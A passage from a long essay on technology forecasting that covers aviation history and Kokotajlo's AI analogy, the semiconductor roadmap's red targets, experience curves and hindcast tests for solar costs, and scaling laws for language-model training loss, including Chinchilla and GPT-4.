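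Waiting for a blueprint would have been worse, because it would have given forecasters only about a year's notice, and only if the Wrights had shown them the design. The brothers had something close to a blueprint by the end of 1902, when their glider turned and landed under full control and they could calculate from their wind-tunnel tables how much thrust a powered version would need. They applied for a patent in March 1903 and made their first powered flight that December.

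### Kokotajlo's argument from birds to brains

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to make an argument about artificial intelligence. He imagined two people debating flight in the late 1800s. "Shorty" says that engine power and weight are the key variables, and that once engines match bird muscle, somebody will build a flying machine within a few years. "Longs" answers that birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, that nobody knows how, and that evolution needed vast numbers of generations to produce these abilities. In the modern version, Shorty's key variables are the size of a neural network and the length of its training, and the example from nature is a human brain learning over a lifetime instead of a bird.

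Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he saw the data. An assistant then collected figures for historical engines, and the graph showed that the first flight happened at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment affected who invented flight but not the decade in which it was invented.

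Kokotajlo's comparison of engines with bird muscle was not a forecast, because he already knew when flight had happened. He also admitted that the data were incomplete and that many of the steam figures counted a whole locomotive as the engine. A further difficulty is that Langley's machine crashed even though its engine gave about six times as much power per pound as the Wrights', which was near parity with bird muscle. Parity made it likely that someone would soon succeed, but not that any particular machine would fly. That is enough for Kokotajlo's argument, because he claims that a good design gets easier to find and says outright that enlarging a bad one does not make it work.

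The larger part of the essay concerns what people may infer from a natural example that they do not understand. Evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient organs whether or not a simple, wasteful machine could do the same job. A brain ten times as large would cost an animal far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution would favour clever shortcuts even if sheer size would have worked. In terms of probability,

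P(brains look mysterious | AI is easy) ≈ P(brains look mysterious | AI is hard)

and evidence that is equally likely either way should not change anyone's mind. A sceptic who points to some property of brains has to show that AI needs it, and also that engineers won't find it soon after the key variables reach the right level. Aeroplanes never needed a bird's energy efficiency. They did need control, and inventors got it quickly.

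This part of the argument is strong, and Newcomb's example illustrates it. He listed the advantages of muscle over any motor, such as flexibility and instant response to the brain, but the Wrights flew without them. However, the argument only removes a reason for pessimism. It gives no reason to think that size and training time are the right variables, and Kokotajlo says the precedent of flight is weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

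### Fusion and other objections

Readers criticised the choice of flight as an example. One rewrote the dialogue to be about fusion, with Shorty naming temperature and pressure as the key variables and promising that stronger magnets would solve the remaining problems. Tokamak plasmas became hotter than the Sun's centre in the 1970s, but this did not lead to power stations. Kokotajlo granted that flight was a single case and that others might support the opposite conclusion. He suggested that the two cases differ because extra engine power makes an aircraft easier to control, whereas extra heat may not do the same for a plasma. He thought extra computing power resembles engine power because researchers can use it to try out more designs.

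His critic then weakened the counterexample by arguing that fusion does depend mainly on measurable quantities of this kind, but has to meet a higher threshold than the Sun does. The triple product shows that this is largely right about the physics, but it doesn't make Shorty's method work. The Sun holds its fuel together by gravity and releases very little power for its size, so matching it is the wrong target for a power station, whereas bird muscle happened to be about the right target for flight.

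Kokotajlo's own illustration of the trade between power and control was also mistaken. He proposed that with engines a hundred times stronger, anyone could fly a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor at each tip. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not steady a machine hanging from its rotors. Kokotajlo conceded the mistake and called it embarrassing, but maintained that his general point was sound. Santos-Dumont's flight supports that point, but Kokotajlo made the same kind of mistake that killed early aviators, who also assumed that their aircraft would stay balanced without their help.

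The sharpest disagreement was over what increasing an input, such as engine power, achieves. A better engine can help inventors test ideas, or it can make worse ideas good enough. The critic accepted both for flight, but doubted that trying a thousand large networks would reveal a missing principle unless very little was missing. Kokotajlo agreed that it would work only under that condition. Shorty and Longs disagreed about how much is missing, and the history of aeroplanes can't settle that. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which is some reason to think such intelligence is harder to copy.

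Kokotajlo wanted someone to collect other cases in which people have tried to build something that already existed in nature, to see whether flight was typical. His critic suggested microscopic machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that such machines are possible, and chipmakers can make features far smaller than a bacterium, but nobody has built one from scratch.

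## Chips and solar panels: trends that continued through unknown designs

A forecaster in the 1890s could use the history of aircraft engines to estimate when people would first fly. Forecasting computer chips was easier because working chips already existed, so forecasters only had to estimate how much better the next ones would be.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on one chip had doubled about every year since 1959. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from roughly 60 components to 65,000, and in 1975 he revised the expected rate to a doubling every two years. The trend became known as Moore's law. People still quote it with different rates, which give very different results over long periods. Over 15 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the number of components by about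 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 180.

Moore's law depended on making components smaller, and each reduction needed new machines and materials. In 1992 the American chip industry began publishing a roadmap of what it would need and when. The roadmap became international in 1998. For the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States volunteered. Its tables list what factories would have to achieve, up to 15 years ahead, to stay on the trend.

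The colour of each cell in the tables shows how ready the industry was. White means that companies had a manufacturing method and were improving it, yellow means that they knew of one, and red means that "manufacturable solutions are not known". In most of the tables the red began within five years, so for the other ten years the engineers were publishing targets that they did not know how to meet.

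They called the band of red the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 they thought it might stop further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they brought the date forward to as early as 2003. They also admitted that red covered two very different expectations. They thought the industry would meet some red targets eventually, perhaps late, but would never meet others, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. Readers could not tell from the colour which expectation applied to a given target.

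### How the red targets turned out

The table compares five expectations from the 2001 edition with what happened. The half-pitch in the first row is half the distance from one line to the next in the finest repeating pattern on a chip. It is the usual measure of how finely a factory can print.

| Expectation in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Memory chips with a half-pitch of 22 nanometres in 2016 | About 22 to 24 nanometres |
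| A new gate insulator around 2005 | November 2007 |
| A successor to optical printing for 45 nanometres, due in 2010 | 2019 |
| Transistor gates 9 nanometres long in 2016 | About 20 nanometres |
| Clock speed of nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016 | About 4 gigahertz |

The gate insulator is a success, though slightly late. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns a current in the silicon below it on or off. A thin layer of insulator separates the gate from the silicon. By 2001 this layer, made of silicon dioxide, was getting thinner than 2 nanometres, only a few atoms across, and electrons were leaking through it and draining batteries. IRDS (2023), the roadmap's successor, charts this problem under the title "The end is near".

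The ITRS experts wanted a material with a higher dielectric constant, κ, which measures how strongly an insulator passes on the gate's electric field. The effect on the silicon depends on κ divided by thickness, so a material with five times the κ of silicon dioxide can be five times as thick and work equally well. Researchers were studying several candidates, but nobody could yet manufacture chips with them, and the gate electrode would have to change too. Intel solved both problems with a hafnium-based insulator and metal gates, about two years after the roadmap's date. The experts had expected low-power chips for portable devices to need the new insulator first, but it arrived in fast processors for desktops and servers.

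Printing took longer. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon, and the smallest half-pitch they can print in one exposure is about

half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With light of 193 nanometres and the best lens that works in air, with an aperture of about 0.93, the limit is 52 nanometres. The ITRS experts therefore concluded that optical printing would fail at 45 nanometres. They named extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light and beams of electrons as possible replacements. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so the machines need mirrors and a vacuum.

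EUV printing entered mass production in 2019, nine years after the date for 45 nanometres. Electron beams never replaced optical printing for mass-produced chips, and factories never adopted the 157-nanometre light that the 2001 experts expected them to use within a few years. In 2002 Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, argued for putting water between the lens and the silicon instead. The water raised the aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit to 36 nanometres. Factories then learned to print a fine pattern in two or four rounds, with each round adding some of the lines.

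These workarounds kept the half-pitch almost exactly on the forecast schedule, although the forecasts of which machines would achieve this were mostly wrong. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) put the half-pitch of memory chips at 24 nanometres in 2015 and 22 in 2017, while the 2001 target had been 22 in 2016. For a half-pitch of 14 to 20 nanometres, it still listed EUV as only one option, alongside printing in four rounds with the old light and using materials whose molecules arrange themselves into patterns.

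Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, by contrast fell short of its projections. The 2001 tables projected a rise from 1.7 gigahertz that year to 6.7 in 2007 and nearly 29 in 2016. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the company cancelled the 4-gigahertz version that October. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors could run at about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, still below the projection for 2007.

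Heat was the obstacle. The power that a chip's switching uses is roughly proportional to

voltage² × clock speed

For decades, smaller transistors had worked at lower voltages, so designers could raise the speed without overheating the chip. Then leakage stopped the voltage from falling much further. The ITRS experts had already calculated that within 15 years high-performance processors would produce 25 times more heat than their packaging could handle, and they left designers to find a solution. Designers responded by putting several slower processors on each chip, which made the clock-speed target irrelevant.

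### Why some walls had a way round

The essay *Technology Forecasting* gives a reason to expect red targets to fall. Critics often treat a technology as a chain in which every link must hold, find one weak link and declare the whole thing impossible. But engineers can replace the link. If there are k independent ways to solve a problem and each has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one works is

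1 − (1 − p)^k

If four methods each have an independent 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87 per cent. A critic in 2001 could have been right to doubt each proposed replacement for optical printing and still have been wrong about the half-pitch. According to the essay, a long exponential trend may be a stack of S-shaped curves, in which a new method takes over as each old one levels off. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way.

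The formula fails when one cause can stop every method from working. Engineers had many ideas for faster transistors, but the faster they ran them, the more heat they had to remove. *Technology Forecasting* makes an exception for limits that apply to every version of a system, such as those of thermodynamics. In 2001, forecasters could have known that a 29-gigahertz processor would need a solution to the heat problem, even though they could not have known how factories would print 22-nanometre patterns. Like Lawson's condition for fusion, the heat problem applies to all possible designs, so knowing about it can improve a forecast long before anyone has a blueprint.

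Trends also need sustained effort to continue. Bloom (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People who extrapolated Moore's law by date were also assuming, usually without saying so, that chip companies would keep hiring more researchers. Fusion's triple product stopped rising when governments were slow to fund the next machine, whereas chip companies could fund each generation of chips by selling the previous one.

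### Did the roadmap make its own forecasts come true?

The roadmap was a plan as well as a forecast, which weakens it as evidence. Its contributors wrote that they had put it together "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. Their overall targets served partly as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the caution of the specialists working on each part of the process. A company could safely start developing a new lens years ahead if it knew that the makers of light sources, masks and chemicals were aiming for the same year. Without the published dates, the industry might have progressed more slowly.

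Coordination probably helped, but it can't explain the whole trend, which was nearly 30 years old when the first roadmap appeared, although Moore's own forecast may have served as an informal target before then. The roadmap also coordinated work toward clock speeds of 29 gigahertz, gates 9 nanometres long and an early replacement for optical printing. The industry missed all three, so publishing a target was not enough to make it come true.

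A forecast that helps to fulfil itself is still accurate, and it would have been useful to someone planning to buy computers in 2016. The objection applies to using the chip record as a guide to other technologies. The American fusion plan of 1976 also set out dates and steps for a whole field, but no customers were waiting to buy each intermediate machine.

The industry's measures also became less reliable. Companies kept announcing new generations at regular intervals, each named after a smaller number of nanometres, long after those numbers had stopped matching any length on the chip. A forecaster who counted generations by name would have seen a smoother trend than one who measured the transistors.

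Forecasts that the trend would end have a poor record too. According to HPCwire, the final ITRS criticized publications for having announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s. The roadmap also forecast that the traditional shrinking of transistors would become uneconomic in 2021. Manufacturers have since found ways to pack transistors more densely, though progress is slower and more expensive than it was in the 1990s.

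### Wright's law

Solar panels are a test case with less central planning, and they also improved through changes that nobody had specified in advance. Manufacturers cut the slices of crystalline silicon thinner than in early panels, wasted less silicon and redesigned the cells several times. Many researchers had expected thin films of other materials to replace these slices, but crystalline silicon still accounts for well over 90 per cent of panels sold.

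The usual formula for such improvement comes from aeroplanes. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them, in the way that Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* describes. In symbols,

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, a sets the starting cost and b sets how fast it falls. This is an experience curve. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage fall is the same for every doubling.

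Suppose the cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If panels cost $1 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them, they will cost 80 cents at 200 gigawatts, 64 cents at 400 and 51 cents at 800. After ten doublings they will cost 11 cents.

These forecasts have no dates. To add dates, the forecaster also needs to predict how fast people will buy panels. If total production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. If factories instead make a steady 100 gigawatts a year, total production takes one year to double from 100 to 200 gigawatts, two years to double again and four years to double after that. The cost then falls more slowly each year, although the law still holds.

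The first case explains why Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart. If Q grows exponentially at a rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt), substituting it into Wright's law gives

cost = a × Q₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential fall with time, at the rate b × g. The laws differ only when growth speeds up or slows down. If production began to double every two years instead of three, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by nearly 11 per cent a year instead of 7, while Moore's law would predict no change.

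The difference matters to a government because under Wright's law, buying more panels makes them cheap sooner, while under Moore's law they get cheaper over time anyway. Way (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts*, used tested cost forecasts to compare ways of replacing fossil fuels, and found that replacing them quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting climate damage. The historical curves cannot fully show which law describes the cause, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers.

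### Testing the curves on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the two laws and four rival formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, beer and solar panels, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each year in a series, they fitted every formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. This method, called hindcasting, prevents a formula from doing well merely because someone fitted it to the costs it was supposed to predict.

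| Formula | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Total production so far |
| Wright with a lag | Total production up to a year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production |

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. Goddard's formula, which is based only on economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. It combines two causes that rose together, which made it flexible enough to fit past data but unreliable for forecasting.

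Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Wright's and Moore's laws were about equally accurate because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one of the two laws makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction, so a forecaster gains little reassurance when they agree.

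Nagy and colleagues also published their own forecast, using solar data up to 2009. They expected electricity from household solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. In the United States, the actual cost in 2020 was near or above 12 cents. The panels had become very cheap, but a household also pays for wiring, labour and the installer's sales costs, which fell more slowly.

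### How forecast errors grow

A forecaster who extends a trend should also know how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock, n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Shocks have lasting effects in this method, unlike in a straight line drawn through the points. If a silicon shortage makes panels more expensive this year, the forecaster expects next year's price to fall from the new, higher level rather than return to the old line.

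The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, for which only the first and last prices are needed. The expected squared error when forecasting τ years ahead is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the usual size of a yearly shock. The first term is there because shocks accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast, and a longer history reduces it. The square root of the formula gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of K.

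| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts covering 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. After they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some sign that progress was slower than the trend implied.

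Costs fell at very different rates, by about 39 per cent a year for transistors, about 10 per cent for solar panels and 2 per cent for American milk. Costs that fell faster were generally also subject to larger shocks. The calculation used no information about how any of these products worked. Farmer and Lafond accept that every technology has its own story, but their results show that forecasters can often predict costs without knowing it.

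The solar panel data covered 33 yearly price changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. From a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013, these figures give a middle estimate of 15 cents in 2030, in 2013 money, and about a 5 per cent chance that the 2030 price will be no lower than the 2013 price. The middle estimate for 2024 is 27 cents. By the end of that year, Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, though many were losing money in a price war. That price is far below the middle estimate but inside the wide 95 per cent range of about 6 cents to $1.30.

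### Experts against curves

These tests do not show whether someone who knew the designs would have forecast better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert elicitations with four statistical methods. Expert elicitations are structured surveys in which specialists estimate a future cost and how uncertain they are about it. The statistical methods extend past costs, some with Wright's law and some with Moore's. They used only the published history of costs, while the specialists could also consider laboratory results, planned factories and designs not yet on sale.

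The researchers collected 25 sets of expert forecasts from surveys held between 2007 and 2016, and had actual 2019 costs for six of the technologies. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, these were nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water). The researchers then applied the statistical methods as if forecasting from various past dates, at most ten years before 2019, and compared the expert and statistical forecasts with the actual costs.

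CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the curves' middle estimates were closer than the experts' to the average 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. The curves' 90 per cent ranges also contained the real cost much more often. Each method's middle estimates were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that both methods erred in the same direction because widespread new policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector and made the past a poor guide.

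The experts' ranges were too narrow, and a wider range contains more outcomes regardless of what the forecaster knows. This explains part of the curves' advantage, but not their better middle estimates. The experts could have matched the curves by copying the trend, but what they knew about the designs seems to have moved their estimates away from it and, on average, further from the actual outcomes.

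Six technologies are a small sample, however, and they influence one another. A single clean-energy policy can make wind turbines, solar panels and electrolysers cheaper together, so the test contains fewer than six independent results. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that curves are better in most cases. Experts are also often the only source for a new technology with no cost history. In a 2020 survey, five years after an earlier one, wind specialists forecast costs that could give wind a larger role than people had expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* attributes this partly to the cost reductions since the first survey, which suggests that the experts' forecasts had to some extent followed the cost curve.

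Forecasts for nuclear power showed the same weakness over a longer period. Engineers had complete reactor designs, but for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. The cost of electricity from new plants rose two- or threefold, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000 from its 1956 level. Forecasters could not work out from a reactor's design what it would cost to build under changing safety rules.

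Knowledge of a design can help forecasters choose past technologies to compare it with. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, by Sievert and colleagues (2024), describes one way to do this. The team asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to vary from site to site, rather than what it would cost. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for past technologies with similar ratings. A solar panel is simple, and factories make millions of identical ones, so its cost should fall faster than that of a power station built to suit its site. When the team tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and a kind of plant that concentrates sunlight with mirrors, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 per cent with the actual costs.

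This method uses the design to choose a curve, then forecasts from that curve. It needs only a rough description of the product, much less than a blueprint. But it doesn't guarantee that costs will keep falling at the same rate. Gambhir (2021) warns that they may fall at different speeds as a technology matures, and that material shortages or efficiency limits may stop the fall.

A forecaster with little data also has to decide what counts as one technology. An electrolyser plant, for example, includes the stack that splits the water, the equipment around it and installation. Factories in different regions, making different types, may or may not benefit from one another's experience. *The structure of technological learning* finds that reasonable assumptions about this give materially different cost forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. Extending a curve therefore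 takes more judgment early in a technology's life than after 30 years.

### The official solar forecasts

Government agencies and energy modellers usually did not extend the curve. The main scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* showed the world reaching 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that figure around the beginning of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had roughly ten times as much.

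Extending the past growth rate would have given a better forecast. At the end of 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the total had grown by nearly 40 per cent a year since 2000. At that rate it would have passed 180 gigawatts early in 2016, about a year later than it did. For years afterwards, the agency's main scenarios showed annual additions staying about level, but each time they rose. The blogger Scott Alexander has since brought this record into the debate about AI forecasts.

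The agency defends these as scenarios rather than forecasts. They describe what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already announced, which makes them conditional predictions in Popper's terms, and governments went on to adopt stronger policies. This defence is fair for any single edition but less convincing for a long series, since a reader could see that governments kept adding policies and that panels kept getting cheaper.

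Cost projections have the same bias. *Are we too pessimistic?* found that about half of the projections for 2050 were similar to current prices, according to pv magazine. Large solar plants cost roughly $500 per kilowatt of capacity to build in 2023, and some projections for 2050 were 30 per cent above current prices. *Clean technology cost projections*, which collects such figures for energy modellers, notes that many remain too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries, and warns that they can lead planners to invest in the wrong technologies.

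The modellers knew how solar panels worked, what the next factories would look like, and which improvements were already under way, but not which ones engineers would think of later. If they counted only the improvements they could name, they would expect progress to slow after a few years, no matter how often it had failed to slow before. This forecasting method relies on the argument from missing blueprints, and it led to forecasts that systematically underestimated progress in solar panels.

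### What the data leave out

All these successes concern technologies that already worked. The database of Nagy and colleagues includes only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of figures for both cost and production. Nuclear-pulse rockets and fusion power stations have no such figures, and neither did powered aircraft in 1903. Products that failed within a few years of going on sale are missing too, so the database provides very little evidence about when a technology will first work, or whether it ever will.

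Farmer and Lafond narrowed the field further by removing 13 of their 66 technologies, including petrol, crude oil, sugar and nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant improvement. They tested for improvement over the whole of each series, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone making a forecast in the middle of a series could not have known which technologies would pass, so the filter probably makes their method look somewhat better than it would have been in practice. Nagy and colleagues did not apply this filter, and they found broadly similar regularities.

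Predicting which new technologies will succeed is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs and found the forecasts poor. It attributes this partly to the magazine's likely emphasis on scientific advances. It suggests looking instead for components that have been improving quickly for a long time, as lasers and chips had before new products used them. This is also trend extrapolation, which works only once there is something to measure.

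A cost curve can still give a date for one type of arrival, the moment when an existing product becomes cheaper than a rival. Farmer and Lafond worked through an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and had no tendency to become cheaper. If its price never moves at all, the panels have to become three times cheaper, and at a drift of −0.10 a year that takes

ln(3) / 0.10 ≈ 11 years

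The forecast therefore gives panels a 50 per cent chance of being the cheaper of the two in 2024, rising to about 72 per cent in 2030. The calculation doesn't require a design for the 2024 panels, but it does require a product already in production, its price history and a known price to compare it with.

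## Language-model training: predicting error from computing power

Forecasters could extend the price curve of solar panels because factories were already making panels. Developers of language models, the AI systems that produce text, similarly have a training recipe that works and measurements from small models made with it. Before paying for a much larger model, they use those measurements to forecast how well it will predict text.

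### What training loss measures

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Its loss at that point is

−ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 1/2, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 1/100, it is 4.6. Training loss is the average over a very large number of tokens.

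A loss of L is roughly equivalent to choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 10.8. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about seven tokens. Loss never reaches zero, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine what a person will write next.

Developers can forecast a model's average error without knowing what the model will learn, much as a life insurer can forecast next year's claims without knowing who will die. The average covers grammar, arithmetic, cooking and everything else in the text. If a larger model improves at cooking sooner than expected and at arithmetic later, the differences partly cancel out. Like the insurer, developers need records of past cases, and the next case must resemble them.

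### How researchers found the curves

At the Chinese company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They started with a small share of each data set, roughly doubled it again and again, and looked for the best model size at each step. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law,

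error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples. Theorists had mostly predicted that β would be −0.5 or −1, but the measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation β was about −0.13, so doubling the data cut the error by roughly 8.5 per cent, where an exponent of −0.5 would have cut it by 29 per cent.

Better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu recommended more data and computing power as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they thought often depended on "unreliable epiphany". Popper and Deutsch would agree that nobody can predict when an epiphany will come, but the team had found a kind of progress that people could forecast without one.

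Three years later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, another name for a network's weights. When they made the best use of an amount of computing C, the loss was

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

with C₀ a fitted constant. Ten times the computing therefore cut the loss by 11 per cent. The shape of the network mattered little. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without following a single molecule.

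Kaplan and colleagues also knew that the power law had to fail eventually, because the error it predicted would fall below the uncertainty in language itself. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters. They expected the law to break down at or before that point, but warned that their estimate of the point could be ten times too high or too low.

The equations were also wrong about how to divide extra computing power between model size and training text. They implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the difference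 to the earlier team's training schedule, which did not adjust to the amount of text in each run. The earlier team had also used mostly very small models, and the curve bends slightly as models grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version of the law by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a varied collection, and scored 67.6 per cent on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0. The 2020 law had correctly predicted that larger runs would do better, but developers who used it to choose model sizes had built models that were too large for the computing power they used.

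### The 2022 formula, worked through

From their runs, Hoffmann's team fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term estimates the uncertainty in the text itself, which would remain for a perfect predictor. The second is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The table gives the result for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as much of both.

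| | N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion | N = 700 billion, D = 14 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the text | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Equally likely tokens | 7.0 | 6.1 |

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs a hundred times as much computing as the first. The extra computing halves the reducible part of the loss, and the model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of seven equally likely tokens to six.

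The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots on a published graph, then fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published constants worse. The original error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected formula is

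L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. The two versions differ by less than 2 per cent for Chinchilla, but they disagree about what is possible beyond it. The original forecast for the larger model, 1.81, is just below the corrected formula's floor of 1.82, which no model could reach at any size. The corrected floor is itself uncertain by about 0.03, so the data can't settle the matter.

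Either version forecasts the level of error for given inputs. As with Wright's law, the date when error reaches that level depends on how fast the inputs grow. A hundredfold increase in the computing used for the largest training runs takes 3.3 years if that computing grows fourfold a year, and 6.6 years if it doubles each year.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

A forecast of a new training run is stronger evidence than a fit to past runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast was for loss on a body of OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate, and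 its graph shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the curve.

This extrapolation is much longer than the one used for ITER. OpenAI's staff could not describe what their network would learn, but their forecast was far more accurate than the first forecasts for the National Ignition Facility, whose physicists had a complete target design.

The test has weaknesses. OpenAI did not publish the size of the error, the size of the model or the amount of computing, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The test also covered only one run, and the company chose what to report. The engineers created part of the regularity themselves, since a large part of the project went into making training behave the same way at every size. They were working to keep the result on the curve, as people in the chip industry did with its roadmap.

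Independent research supports the general pattern. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the floor get about 0.05, the value from 2020. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refits the Chinchilla formula to the smaller DeepMind runs and uses it to forecast the larger ones. The formula fits the full data well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and forecast runs widens.

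OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, is closer to a measure of ability than error is. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate in each group. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

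The method works only if every small model in the fit can solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. It can therefore forecast how an existing ability will improve, but not when an ability the small models lack will appear.

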